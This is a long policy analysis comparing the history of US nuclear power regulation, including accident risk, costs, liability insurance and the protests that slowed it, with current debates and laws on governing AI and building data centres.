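| Yearly chance of a meltdown at each reactor | Expected meltdowns | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.45 | 64% |
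| 1 in 100,000 | 0.045 | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0045 | Over 99% |

The record is strong evidence against an annual risk of 1 in 1,000 per reactor, but it is not enough to distinguish reliably between lower risks. That difference can determine whether a rule is worth its cost. Suppose that a severe accident would cost $200 billion and that a rule costs $10 million a year at each reactor. If the rule cuts the annual risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, it saves an expected $18 million a year and is worth having. If it cuts the risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, it saves an expected $1.8 million a year, less than a fifth of its cost. In both cases the most likely result is decades without a meltdown, so supporters can credit the rule for the good record while critics call it unnecessary.

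Regulators try to get around this by studying near misses. For each one, the NRC estimates the chance that it would have led to core damage, and by this measure events have become rarer and less dangerous. But the estimates depend on how well engineers understand the way accidents develop. In the sample David and colleagues studied, the reactor with the lowest risk of unplanned outages before 1979 was Three Mile Island 1, the twin of the one that melted. It had the same valve flaw, which had not shown up in its outage record.

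### Deaths from the fuels burned instead

Rules that prevented reactors from opening could also have caused deaths, because coal and gas power stations pollute the air. In a 2017 study of seven countries, Lang calculated what would have happened if nuclear power had kept growing, and its costs had kept falling, as they did before the late 1960s and 1970s. He assumed that the extra reactors would have replaced coal and gas plants, and multiplied the electricity involved by published death rates for each fuel. On the most favourable assumptions, the world would have avoided 9.5 million deaths by 2015.

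Lang's estimate depends mainly on the assumption that the early trends could have lasted, which would have brought reactor costs down to about a tenth of their actual level. Early American prices, which included the loss-making turnkey plants, are a poor basis for a fifty-year forecast. Lang also counts every reactor the world did not build, whatever the reason. Only the share that safety rules prevented would count against regulation, and cost studies disagree on how large that share was.

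The deaths prevented by a single reactor can be estimated without the forecast. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. Lang's upper figures imply roughly 50 deaths per terawatt-hour from the coal and gas replaced, so the reactor would prevent about 400 deaths a year. If it replaced cleaner fossil plants that caused 10 deaths per terawatt-hour, it would prevent about 80. The benefit would be smaller if it replaced hydroelectric power or produced unneeded electricity.

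Even the lower figure is large compared with the radiation deaths expected from Three Mile Island, so a rule that keeps a useful reactor from opening is justified only if it prevents a substantial risk. But weaker rules could also leave a country with fewer reactors if they led to an accident. Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor, cost billions of dollars and increased public distrust of nuclear power.

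## How people argue from nuclear power to AI

Investors, company heads, campaigners and academics all cite nuclear power when they argue about AI, but they draw different lessons from it. Some take it as a warning against regulation, and others as a warning about accidents. A third group wants to copy parts of nuclear regulation, and a fourth sees it as evidence that people can hold back a profitable technology.

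### Overregulation as the danger

The best-known warning against regulation comes from a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, blames the decline of nuclear power on the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that society should restrict a new technology until its makers can show that it is safe. He calls the result "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". His argument has four steps:

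1. Nuclear fission could have given people almost unlimited clean energy.
2. Excessive caution stopped them from building it.
3. People now want to apply the same caution to AI, which could prevent many deaths from disease and accidents.
4. Society should therefore reject that caution and let AI develop quickly.

Andreessen asserts the second step without evidence. He says that opponents of nuclear power invented the precautionary principle to stop it, but historians usually trace the principle to West German environmental policy of the early 1970s, which dealt largely with air pollution. He also regrets that the United States never built the 1,000 nuclear plants he says President Nixon wanted by 2000. If each had a capacity of 1,000 megawatts and ran 90 percent of the time, they would have produced about 7,900 terawatt-hours a year, roughly twice what the country generated in 2000. Utilities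 would have cancelled many of them under any rules, unless the electricity had been cheap enough to increase demand enormously.

Marc Andreessen's own firm, a16z, gives a less simple account on its website. It says the US largely stopped building reactors for complex reasons, and that success in nuclear power is "much more about project management, financing, and policy" than about advanced engineering or safety. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* points out that venture capitalists like Andreessen gain if markets alone decide how companies use AI, which is a reason to check his claims but does not make them wrong.

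Matthew Yglesias accepts most of Andreessen's history but rejects his conclusion. In his newsletter, Slow Boring, he agrees that activists in the 1970s pushed for regulation so heavy that it made nuclear power unprofitable, and he shares the anger at those who opposed cheap energy on principle. But he thinks Andreessen moves from the true claim that technology has made people much better off overall to the false claim that every new technology does. Cheaper ways of making fentanyl, for example, have not made people better off. Even reactors need some rules, such as those on waste disposal. Whether to regulate AI therefore depends on what AI might do, and Yglesias compares the arrival of superintelligence to that of technologically advanced aliens, which would be both exciting and frightening.

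One of his readers replied that techno-optimists do not think all progress is good, but they doubt that activists and officials know enough to decide which technologies to allow. This is a better argument than the manifesto's, and nuclear history gives it some support, since the NRC had paid too little attention to the kind of small leak that led to the Three Mile Island accident. But that mistake left the public underprotected, so it supports having more competent regulators at least as much as it supports having fewer rules.

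Other critics object to reducing the history to a slogan. In one online discussion, a participant complained that people on podcasts say nuclear power got overregulated and died, so we shouldn't do that to AI. If AI literally repeated that history, the participant reasoned, changing rules would interrupt training runs, the long computations that produce AI models, until AI cost too much to compete with human workers. Skilled people would leave, and later deregulation could not bring the industry back. The participant found this implausible and suggested vaccine development as a better example of rules that hold back progress. Another participant replied that the slogan was still basically right about the past, because overregulation had played a huge part in making reactors uncompetitive.

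By November 2026 the story was so familiar that transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation*, expected readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, to know it already. The post accepts that ALARA and local opposition did harm, but gives equal billing to competition from natural gas and flat demand for electricity, and says the three are hard to rank. It also points out that the NRC licensed fourteen reactors during the revival that began in the 2000s, of which utilities completed two. The owners of the other twelve had permission to build, so something other than the wait for a licence stopped them. (Safety rules may still have made the licensed designs too expensive.)

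The choice of nuclear power as the example also matters. The economist Quiggin (2023) replied to Andreessen that new reactors have barely kept pace with closures, while solar power has grown from almost nothing to about 400 gigawatts of new capacity a year, nearly the total capacity of all the world's reactors. This comparison overstates solar's output, because solar panels produce much less electricity per gigawatt of capacity than reactors do. Still, solar costs fell steeply while nuclear costs rose, so a forecast for AI based only on nuclear power will be gloomier than one that also considers solar.

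Some policy writers who want AI to develop quickly regard nuclear regulation as a success. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), by Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, credits the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 with helping American companies to innovate safely under a single federal regulator. They want similarly clear, central rules for AI. A single regulator spared utilities a different reactor safety code in every state, but it also kept changing its requirements while plants were under construction, so central rules are not necessarily stable.

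### Accidents and lost trust

People who blame accidents for the decline of nuclear power reach almost the opposite conclusion from Andreessen, though they often share his hopes for AI:

1. Many people supported nuclear power until the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.
2. The accidents turned the public and governments against it, and construction collapsed.
3. An AI disaster could have the same effect.
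4. Modest safety measures now would make such a disaster less likely, so they would protect the industry as well as the public.

A 2025 article on the law and policy website Just Security calls this possible disaster "AI's Chernobyl moment". According to the article, more than half of Americans favoured expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984. It cites a statistical analysis that links Three Mile Island to a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide, and says countries were over 90 percent less likely to build reactors after Chernobyl than before. The AI risks it discusses are hidden flaws in AI-written software and models that help people make biological weapons. It proposes light remedies: expert government staff who test advanced models, a central system for reporting incidents, and an agreed plan for who does what in an emergency.

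In February 2026 Jim Prosser made a related argument about trust, which the technology blogger Gruber (2026) quotes at length. Prosser says that disasters killed nuclear power, but that the industry had no goodwill to draw on when the disasters came because it had spent two decades talking over the public. He thinks AI companies are repeating the mistake when they answer worries about jobs, privacy and children's homework with speeches about the future of civilisation. Lango (2026), in *What the AI Industry Could Learn from the Three Mile Island Meltdown*, told investors about the accident. They more often worry about whether AI companies will run out of chips, power or money.

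US utilities had stopped ordering reactors and were well into cancelling earlier orders before Three Mile Island, so the dates do not support the claim that accidents killed nuclear power in the United States. Prosser says that utilities cancelled more than a hundred reactors after the two accidents, but the Energy Information Administration counts 71 from 1979 to 2003. He also quotes the nuclear pioneer Alvin Weinberg, who admitted in 1976, three years before Three Mile Island, that public acceptance was the question "that we missed rather badly". The industry was therefore losing the public's trust before it had a famous accident.

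A weaker version of the argument still holds, because the Three Mile Island accident did lead to new rules that delayed plants such as Shoreham and Seabrook. A healthy industry might also have suffered more from such an accident, since it would have had more orders to lose.

Someone who fears overregulation can accept all of this and still object to the conclusion. Three Mile Island exposed the public to very little radiation, so perhaps people were wrong to react as they did, and supporters of AI should prepare to resist a similar reaction. Early rules also may not prevent an accident, since Three Mile Island was a licensed plant and its accident followed a decade of growing regulation. The case for early rules is therefore strongest for inexpensive measures that help people notice unexpected dangers, such as incident reporting, and weaker for a long list of requirements written before anyone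 knows which failures matter.

### Nuclear regulation as a model

Other people look at how reactors have operated rather than at how few the country built:

1. A reactor can do great harm, but American plants have done very little to the public.
2. Licensing and continuous oversight deserve much of the credit.
3. Advanced AI could also do great harm, and companies cannot be relied on to prevent it by themselves.
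4. Governments should therefore adapt the tools of nuclear regulation to AI.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, brought this idea to the US Senate in May 2023. According to AIwire (2023), he suggested licensing and testing AI models above a certain level of capability, which some experts applauded and others scorned. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) proposes either licensing or registration, a much lighter requirement. Companies would test their models before release, have outsiders test them too, and publish the results. Experts from different fields would regularly update the standards.

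Altman also cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent, which confuses two kinds of regulation. The NRC licenses reactors, while the IAEA's inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. Much of the criticism of a "nuclear model" for AI concerns the IAEA's task. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) argues that nuclear weapons posed a known and quantifiable danger early on. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, replies that the founders of the nuclear order found the future as uncertain as policymakers find AI today, and that they needed more than a decade after the war to set up the agency. She thinks policymakers can learn from this history but can't use it as a detailed plan.

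In May 2025, Altman told senators that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*). The hearing was about competition with China, and Goldman notes that Altman hardly mentioned safety, which he had discussed at length two years earlier.

Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in safety-critical systems, has defended the nuclear approach more consistently. The news site DailyAI, which likens Willard Libby's 1955 warning about unnecessary regulation to the AI debate, also cites Khlaaf in support of learning from nuclear safety. She and Sofia Guerra both favour nuclear energy. On an AI Now Institute page, Guerra says nuclear energy is safe "because we make it safe", through long licensing reviews and careful study of what goes wrong. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake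 away from catastrophe*, also recommends learning from the nuclear industry.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for advice about AI. Most concern the atomic bomb, arms control or international bodies, but about seven deal with safety regulation inside a country. One proposal from this smaller group is "affirmative safety", under which a developer would have to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set level, rather than the regulator having to prove a danger.

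At a nuclear plant, this kind of proof can be a calculation. Suppose a pipe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking each year, and each of two backup pumps fails 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the core loses its cooling about once in 10 million years. If the pumps always fail together because the same fire disables both, as nearly happened with the safety systems at Browns Ferry, the figure is once in 100,000 years. An AI developer would need similar numbers for how often someone tries to misuse a model, how often the model itself does something dangerous, and how often each safeguard fails.

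The most serious objection to this proposal is that no agreed figures of that kind exist for AI. A regulator would have to either refuse every advanced model or accept guesses. An opinion article in The Hill uses the same difficulty to argue for caution. Its example is a hypothetical race between companies to build fusion plants that work but that nobody can show to be safe. Most readers would presumably want the companies to wait. In practice, fission was regulated less strictly, because the AEC let utilities start building while important safety questions were still open.

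Incident reporting would burden developers less. Hatz cites a proposal by Ortega that AI companies decide in advance which events they must report, so that they cannot argue about it afterwards. The nuclear industry learned the value of incident reporting from the accident at Three Mile Island, where the operators had never heard about a similar stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects to the whole approach, saying that it raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for each sector. Hatz replies to such critics that a comparison can be useful even if the technologies differ, because it can supply concepts, warn against failed policies and make ambitious ones seem possible. These are better reasons to study nuclear history than to copy the NRC.

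As her review describes them, the works on domestic safety regulation don't examine what reactors cost to build or whether licensing raised that cost. She calls this group of writers quite optimistic. Her search may have missed some work on cost, since she used terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation" and left out writing that did not engage closely with nuclear history. Still, the people who recommend nuclear-style licensing for AI seem to be reading different work from the people who warn about its cost.

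### Insurance and the Price-Anderson Act

Some writers want to apply nuclear power's rules on who pays for an accident to AI. In the 1950s, private insurers would cover only part of the possible damage from a reactor, because they had no record of accidents to base prices on. Manufacturers and utilities did not want to risk bankruptcy. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to solve both problems. A utility with a large reactor had to buy all the private insurance available, which was $60 million at the time, and the government promised to pay the next $500 million. The law capped the industry's liability for one accident at the combined $560 million.

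In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with the industry's. The owner of a large reactor now carries $500 million of insurance for the site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors have to contribute up to about $160 million for each reactor, in yearly instalments. With roughly 95 reactors, this gives a fund of about $16 billion:

| Damage from the accident | Site's insurers pay | All reactor owners pay | Above the cap |
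|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor | Nothing |
| $200 billion | $500 million | About $15.5 billion | About $184 billion |

Victims cannot claim compensation from the owner for damage above the cap, though Congress has promised to consider what to do about it. In return, they can get compensation below the cap more easily. The same fund covers the owner, the designer and the suppliers, so victims do not have to work out which company to pursue. After a serious release of radiation, the companies also give up most of their usual legal defences, and victims do not have to prove negligence. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. In 2024 Congress extended the act to 2065.

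The shared fund gives every owner a reason to care about the worst-run plant in the country. The cap weakens the incentive to prevent the largest disasters, because owners aren't liable for damage above it. Critics therefore call the cap a subsidy. The act also complicates Andreessen's story, since the government was protecting the nuclear industry from ruinous lawsuits while regulating it.

Hatz cites a 2024 work by Trout that treats the nuclear liability system as a precedent for handling catastrophic AI accidents. Insurers face the same problem with AI that they once faced with nuclear power, which is how to price a disaster that has not happened. A shared fund would be harder to set up for AI, though, because far fewer companies build the most capable models than own reactors. If five AI companies had to match the reactor owners' $15.5 billion, each would owe about $3 billion after an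 accident, including the four that did not cause it.

### Slowing a valuable technology

Some campaigners find the nuclear story encouraging. They want to slow or stop the development of the most powerful AI, and people often tell them that no society gives up a technology with so much money and national power behind it. They answer:

1. Nuclear power was valuable, and companies and governments wanted it.
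2. Protest and regulation nevertheless stopped or reversed its growth in several countries.
3. Companies and governments want AI for similar reasons.
4. People who consider AI too dangerous could therefore slow it down as well.

One researcher, who had taken part in AI protests, tested this idea on six kinds of technology that had strong commercial or political backing. The researcher spent only a few hours on most of them and then estimated how much protest had raised the chance of each outcome. Some of the estimates were:

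| Outcome | Increase in its probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Germany closes its reactors, 2011–23 | 10–30 |
| Sweden gives up its nuclear weapons programme, 1960s | 1–15 |
| Kazakhstan gives up its Soviet nuclear weapons, 1990s | 5–15 |
| Europe stops approving new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Britain adopts stricter climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |

The estimate means that if Germany had a 50 percent chance of closing its reactors without protests, the protests raised it to between 60 and 80 percent. The researcher had at first subtracted the chance without protests from 100 percent, as if the protests had made closure certain. A reader pointed out that this method would show a 50-percentage-point effect even if the protests had changed nothing. The researcher corrected the definition, but the figures are still informed guesses.

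The German case shows that large profits are not always decisive. In 2010 the government extended the lives of its reactors, a change worth about €73 billion to their owners. Chancellor Angela Merkel reversed course after the Fukushima accident the next year, facing mass protests and a strong Green party, and the last reactors closed in April 2023 despite an energy crisis. But the researcher looked mainly for successful restraint, so the cases cannot show how often protest fails. One reader added that abandoned technologies tend to look doomed in hindsight.

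Another essay predicts that ordinary regulation could stall AI, as it did nuclear power, perhaps for fifty years. The United States built no new nuclear plants from 1978 until 2023, the essay says, because regulators made reactors uneconomic, while the rest of society carried on. Someone told in 1978 that this would happen might have expected the cause to be a war or a dictatorship. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so governments would have few places to watch and would not need the world police state that some opponents of a pause fear.

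The essay gets some of the history wrong. New American orders stopped after 1978, but dozens of reactors already under construction opened in the following years. It also claims that countries still build designs from before 1970, although the AP1000 is much newer. The strongest objection to its argument is that South Korea and China kept building after American orders ended. The essay answers that copying a technology is easier than inventing one, so a pause in the leading country would still slow new inventions. That might satisfy someone who wants more time, but it doesn't address the worry that a single dangerous model anywhere would be a catastrophe.

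Some people who share the campaigners' fears make a different criticism. One commenter on the protest study wanted governments to allow most specialised AI and prevent only systems that might kill everyone. He worried that politicians who respond to public anger would restrict useful products and leave dangerous research alone. The study found that campaigners against genetically modified crops succeeded by talking about injustice and powerful companies more than about risk. Nuclear power gives the commenter's worry some support, because a country that closes reactors and burns more coal may suffer more deaths from air pollution than it avoids from radiation.

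Support for slowing AI has since spread beyond protest groups. Conley (2026), in *‘Hit the Brakes’*, reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly, citing cyberattacks that AI models had recently carried out. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Some who welcomed Amodei's warning wanted Congress and regulators, rather than technology companies, to take the lead.

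### Where the arguments divide

All four groups can agree that American reactor orders ended in 1978, that costs had multiplied, and that public opinion turned. They disagree about the cause and about AI:

| Lesson drawn | Main cause of the decline | Danger from AI | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid overregulation | Rules and activism | Smaller than the harm from delay | Few new rules |
| Avoid an accident | Accidents and lost trust | Serious enough to cause a backlash | Light rules early |
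| Copy nuclear regulation | Seldom discussed | Serious enough to require proof of safety | Licensing, reporting and insurance |
| Slow the technology | Protest and rules | Possibly catastrophic | A pause or strict limits |

Andreessen and the campaigners for a pause disagree sharply about AI, but they give nearly the same account of nuclear power. Both assume that regulation and protest were powerful enough to stop a technology that would otherwise have flourished. If weak demand, expensive borrowing and badly run construction caused much of the decline, nuclear power is weaker evidence that regulation could halt AI development, as Andreessen fears and the campaigners hope.

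Altman's and Yglesias's advice depends less on the history of nuclear power. Altman moved from proposing licences to warning about delay within two years, although no important new evidence about nuclear power in the 1970s emerged in that time. Yglesias accepts that regulation ruined nuclear power but still thinks AI may need limits.

A simple calculation shows why people's views on the danger of AI matter more here than evidence about reactors. Suppose a rule would delay AI's benefits by two years, at a cost of $500 billion a year, and an AI disaster would cost $20 trillion. The rule would cost $1 trillion, so it is worth having only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 5 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 1 percent should reject the rule even if it would remove the danger completely, while someone who puts it at 20 percent and expects the rule to halve it should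 accept. Better evidence about reactors might change their estimates of the rule's cost or effectiveness, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous AI is.

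## Whether the causes of nuclear cost and delay are present in AI

AI shares some of the conditions that made reactors slow and expensive to build, but these conditions affect different parts of the industry. Lawmakers write rules for models, the trained programs that companies sell, while state and local governments decide whether companies may build the data centres that run them. Most warnings about overregulation concern models, but the best-documented delays in 2025 and 2026 were to data centres.

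| Cause of nuclear cost or delay | Present in AI in late 2026? | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duty with no clear stopping point | Partly | EU rules for high-risk systems, which do not yet apply |
| Rules changed during a project | Partly | EU deadlines, New York's law, a federal export order |
| Outsiders who can delay approval | For data centres, but not for models | Local decisions, ballots and state bills |
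| High cost of delay | Yes | Idle chips, and models that soon go out of date |
| Customers who must cover the builder's costs | Mostly not | Utilities that supply data centres |
| Cheap substitutes | Partly | Smaller and cheaper models |
| Skills lost when building stops | No | Construction is still growing |
| One firm's accident harming all | Yes | Bills that followed one company's accident |

### The frontier AI rules in force

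California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026, with some provisions due later, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). The law mainly requires the most advanced developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It also protects whistleblowers.

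New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk explains that the act has two tiers and puts the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers".

The European Union has one set of AI rules for general-purpose models, including the most powerful ones, and another for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit and policing, whatever model they use. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses in July 2026.

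| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Who has the main duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, and enforceable by the EU's AI Office since August 2026 | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, or that the AI Office designates | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity |
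| EU, high-risk systems | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices | Companies that make or use these systems | Manage risks, document the system, provide for human oversight |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
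| New York, RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | The same | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in immediate danger |

An operation here is one step of arithmetic during training. The research group Epoch AI had identified three models above California's threshold by May 2026, and around fifteen more above the EU's, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Companies often keep the number of operations secret, so the true model counts are probably higher.

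None of these laws requires a company to get a licence before it trains or releases a model. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that SB 53 left out the earlier bill's most disputed provisions, including a duty to be able to shut a model down completely. California and New York considered compulsory outside audits but dropped them. Illinois kept them in a law it enacted in mid-2026, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains.

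Actual spending on compliance would be a better test of the burden than the wording of the laws, but a year of SB 53 is a short time to measure it. As a rough guide to the likely scale, if a developer with $500 million in revenue, about the smallest that has the main duties, employed 20 people full-time on SB 53 at $400,000 each, it would spend $8 million a year, or 1.6 percent of its revenue. The share would be far lower at the largest companies. The fines are also small for companies of this size, at no more than $1 million per violation.

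Reactor history gives some reason to take the cost of such duties seriously. Engineering, supervision and similar services accounted for most of the growth in estimated plant costs between 1976 and 1987. But those costs grew partly because crews had to stop and redo physical work, and a safety framework does not delay construction. CSIS also notes that the bills that became law mirror what leading developers already did, so much of the spending would probably have happened anyway.

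### Duties with no stopping point

Critics of ALARA complain that nobody could say when a plant had done enough. The EU's duty for high-risk systems is more open-ended on paper than ALARA is:

| Rule | Wording | Can cost be a reason to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| ALARA, as the NRC defines it | "As low as reasonably achievable", considering the cost of improvements relative to their benefits | Yes |
| EU AI Act, first draft (2021) | Reduce risks "as far as possible" | No |
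| EU AI Act, final text | Reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable" | The text does not say |

The final wording comes from *Article 9*, the European Commission's official online text. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 2 percent of qualified applicants, and its maker could reduce this to 1.9 percent by tripling the program's running costs. The maker could argue under ALARA's definition that the gain was not worth the money, but a literal reading of the EU text requires the improvement because it is technically feasible.

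Europe has already tried a rule like this for medical devices. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes what happened after the Commission objected in 2010 to an industry standard that let manufacturers weigh the cost of reducing a risk. The revised standard ruled out "economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices then reported that they no longer knew when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep comparing costs and benefits but to put the analysis in a separate document. A duty to reduce risk without limit can therefore lead companies to hide their cost analysis as well as to spend too much.

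In practice, certifiers came to accept a manufacturer's use of "state of the art" methods as evidence that it had done enough, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected the same for AI. Companies can then stop once they meet that standard, but it rises whenever a competitor does better. Britain similarly lowered its radiation targets because average doses had fallen.

Their criticism concerned the 2021 draft, and the final text is milder. It covers only risks that a developer can "reasonably" mitigate through design or information, and it calls for an "appropriate balance" among the measures. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the duty as requiring developers to reduce a risk until going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. That is close to Britain's rule for reactors, which limits how much must be spent on safety but favours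 spending more. Teichmann's reading is sensible, but the Act's article never mentions cost, and courts cannot settle whether the reading is correct until the duty applies.

A draft technical standard, EN 18228, may settle it sooner. The standard is meant to turn the duty into a defined process, according to VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026). If it lets companies record why they stopped reducing risk, the EU could avoid the vagueness that the NRC now blames for excessive spending under ALARA.

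None of this yet affects frontier models themselves. Under SB 53, each developer writes its own safety framework and decides how much precaution is enough, which creates the opposite problem of too little precaution. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, wants a federal law requiring developers to avoid releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks. Its paper *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that such a law would give the public recourse against companies that fail to protect it.

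### Rules that change during a project

The EU was very late in postponing its main duties for high-risk AI systems, which were due on 2 August 2026. It adopted the postponement on 29 June, and the change took effect on 27 July. Cooley says the main reason was that technical standards were missing, so companies would have had to show compliance before the benchmarks were finished. The AEC put reactor builders in a similar position when it let them start building before it had settled the rules on emergency cooling.

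Unlike the AEC's changes, this one relaxed the schedule. It was unfair mainly to companies that had paid to prepare on time. Developers with products already on the market did even better, because a company that lawfully sold a system before the new deadline can keep selling the same model without taking on the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This avoids costly rework but also gives the company a reason to put off improvements, including safety improvements.

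The same EU law added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026 and does not exempt systems already on the market. Few people would object to it, but it shows that the EU will impose a new requirement on existing products when it considers the harm serious enough.

New York revised its RAISE Act before the law applied. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and the revised version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the revision cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for any later one. The revision also adopted California's revenue threshold.

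The federal government made the most abrupt change, although the Trump administration had promised to remove burdens on AI. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House then considered making companies submit their most capable models for review before release, but in June it chose a voluntary scheme. On 12 June it also issued an export control directive that barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The directive resembles a late reactor backfit more closely than anything in the state laws does, because it applied to products the company had already finished.

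The rules for AI may change further. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge or override some state AI laws. In July 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A Senate draft would go further, letting the government stop the release of unsafe models and also overriding state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

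Unsettled rules probably cost an AI developer less than they cost a utility. A reactor took about ten years to build, so requirements could change many times during one project. A company that replaces its models within months can usually apply a new rule to the next model, and rewriting a safety document is much cheaper than tearing out a reactor's pipe supports.

### Who can delay a model and who can delay a building

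AI has no equivalent of the reactor hearing, where residents can become parties to the review, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a review before a model is released. The federal government tests some models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but CSIS describes the framework as voluntary.

Data centres are much easier to stop. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. Fortune (2026), using figures from the same group, reports 48 projects worth $156 billion for the whole of 2025. The Brookings think tank's *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) puts the number of projects at roughly the same in both periods, but in these figures only their total value is close. Fortune reported in June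 that the number of active opposition groups had risen from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833.

The $130 billion figure is a poor measure of what opposition costs. Data Center Watch's public summary does not separate blocked projects from delayed ones, so a $5 billion project that loses two months counts as much as one its developer abandons. The total also includes the full planned value of each project, although some might have failed for other reasons, as many reactor orders did.

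Opponents have used several legal means:

- **Local ballots.** Voters in Monterey Park, California, permanently banned data centres in June 2026, according to Teirstein and Yoder, in *America’s data center backlash is bipartisan*.
- **Statewide moratoriums.** Lawmakers proposed them in 14 states in early 2026, and Maine's failed by a single vote in its House. New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on large data centres, which the governor had not said whether she would sign when Teirstein and Yoder wrote.
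- **Local refusals.** Developers have begun to challenge these in court and have won some early victories, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*.

Opposition does not always succeed. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later.

Americans are less willing to live near a data centre than near a reactor. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 2026, 71 percent opposed an AI data centre in their area and 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has not exceeded 63 percent since Gallup first asked in 2001. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found lower opposition to data centres, 49 percent in the spring and 61 percent by the summer.

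Brookings sees these disputes as a substitute for a fight about AI itself, which people otherwise have few ways to influence. Gallup's survey only partly supports this. Half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources such as water and electricity, and about a fifth mentioned the local quality of life. Worries about AI accounted for a smaller part of the opposition.

Repealing SB 53 would not get a data centre approved in Monterey Park, where voters acted over air, water and public health. Delays in building data centres are therefore weak evidence that safety rules for models are stifling AI. A moratorium on data centres could slow the whole industry by limiting its computing power, but it would not make any model safer.

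Data-centre opponents also tend to act earlier than the governments that kept Shoreham and Seabrook idle. A developer refused permission before construction loses its plans and perhaps some land, but can often try another town. A statewide moratorium is harder to avoid, and could be much more expensive if it stopped half-built projects.

### What a month of delay costs

Idle chips lose value faster than an idle reactor. Suppose that a company has bought $10 billion of chips and writes off their cost evenly over five years. It loses $10 billion divided by 60, or about $167 million, for each month they stand unused:

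| Time idle | Value lost | Share of purchase price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $167 million | 1.7% |
| 6 months | $1 billion | 10% |
| 12 months | $2 billion | 20% |

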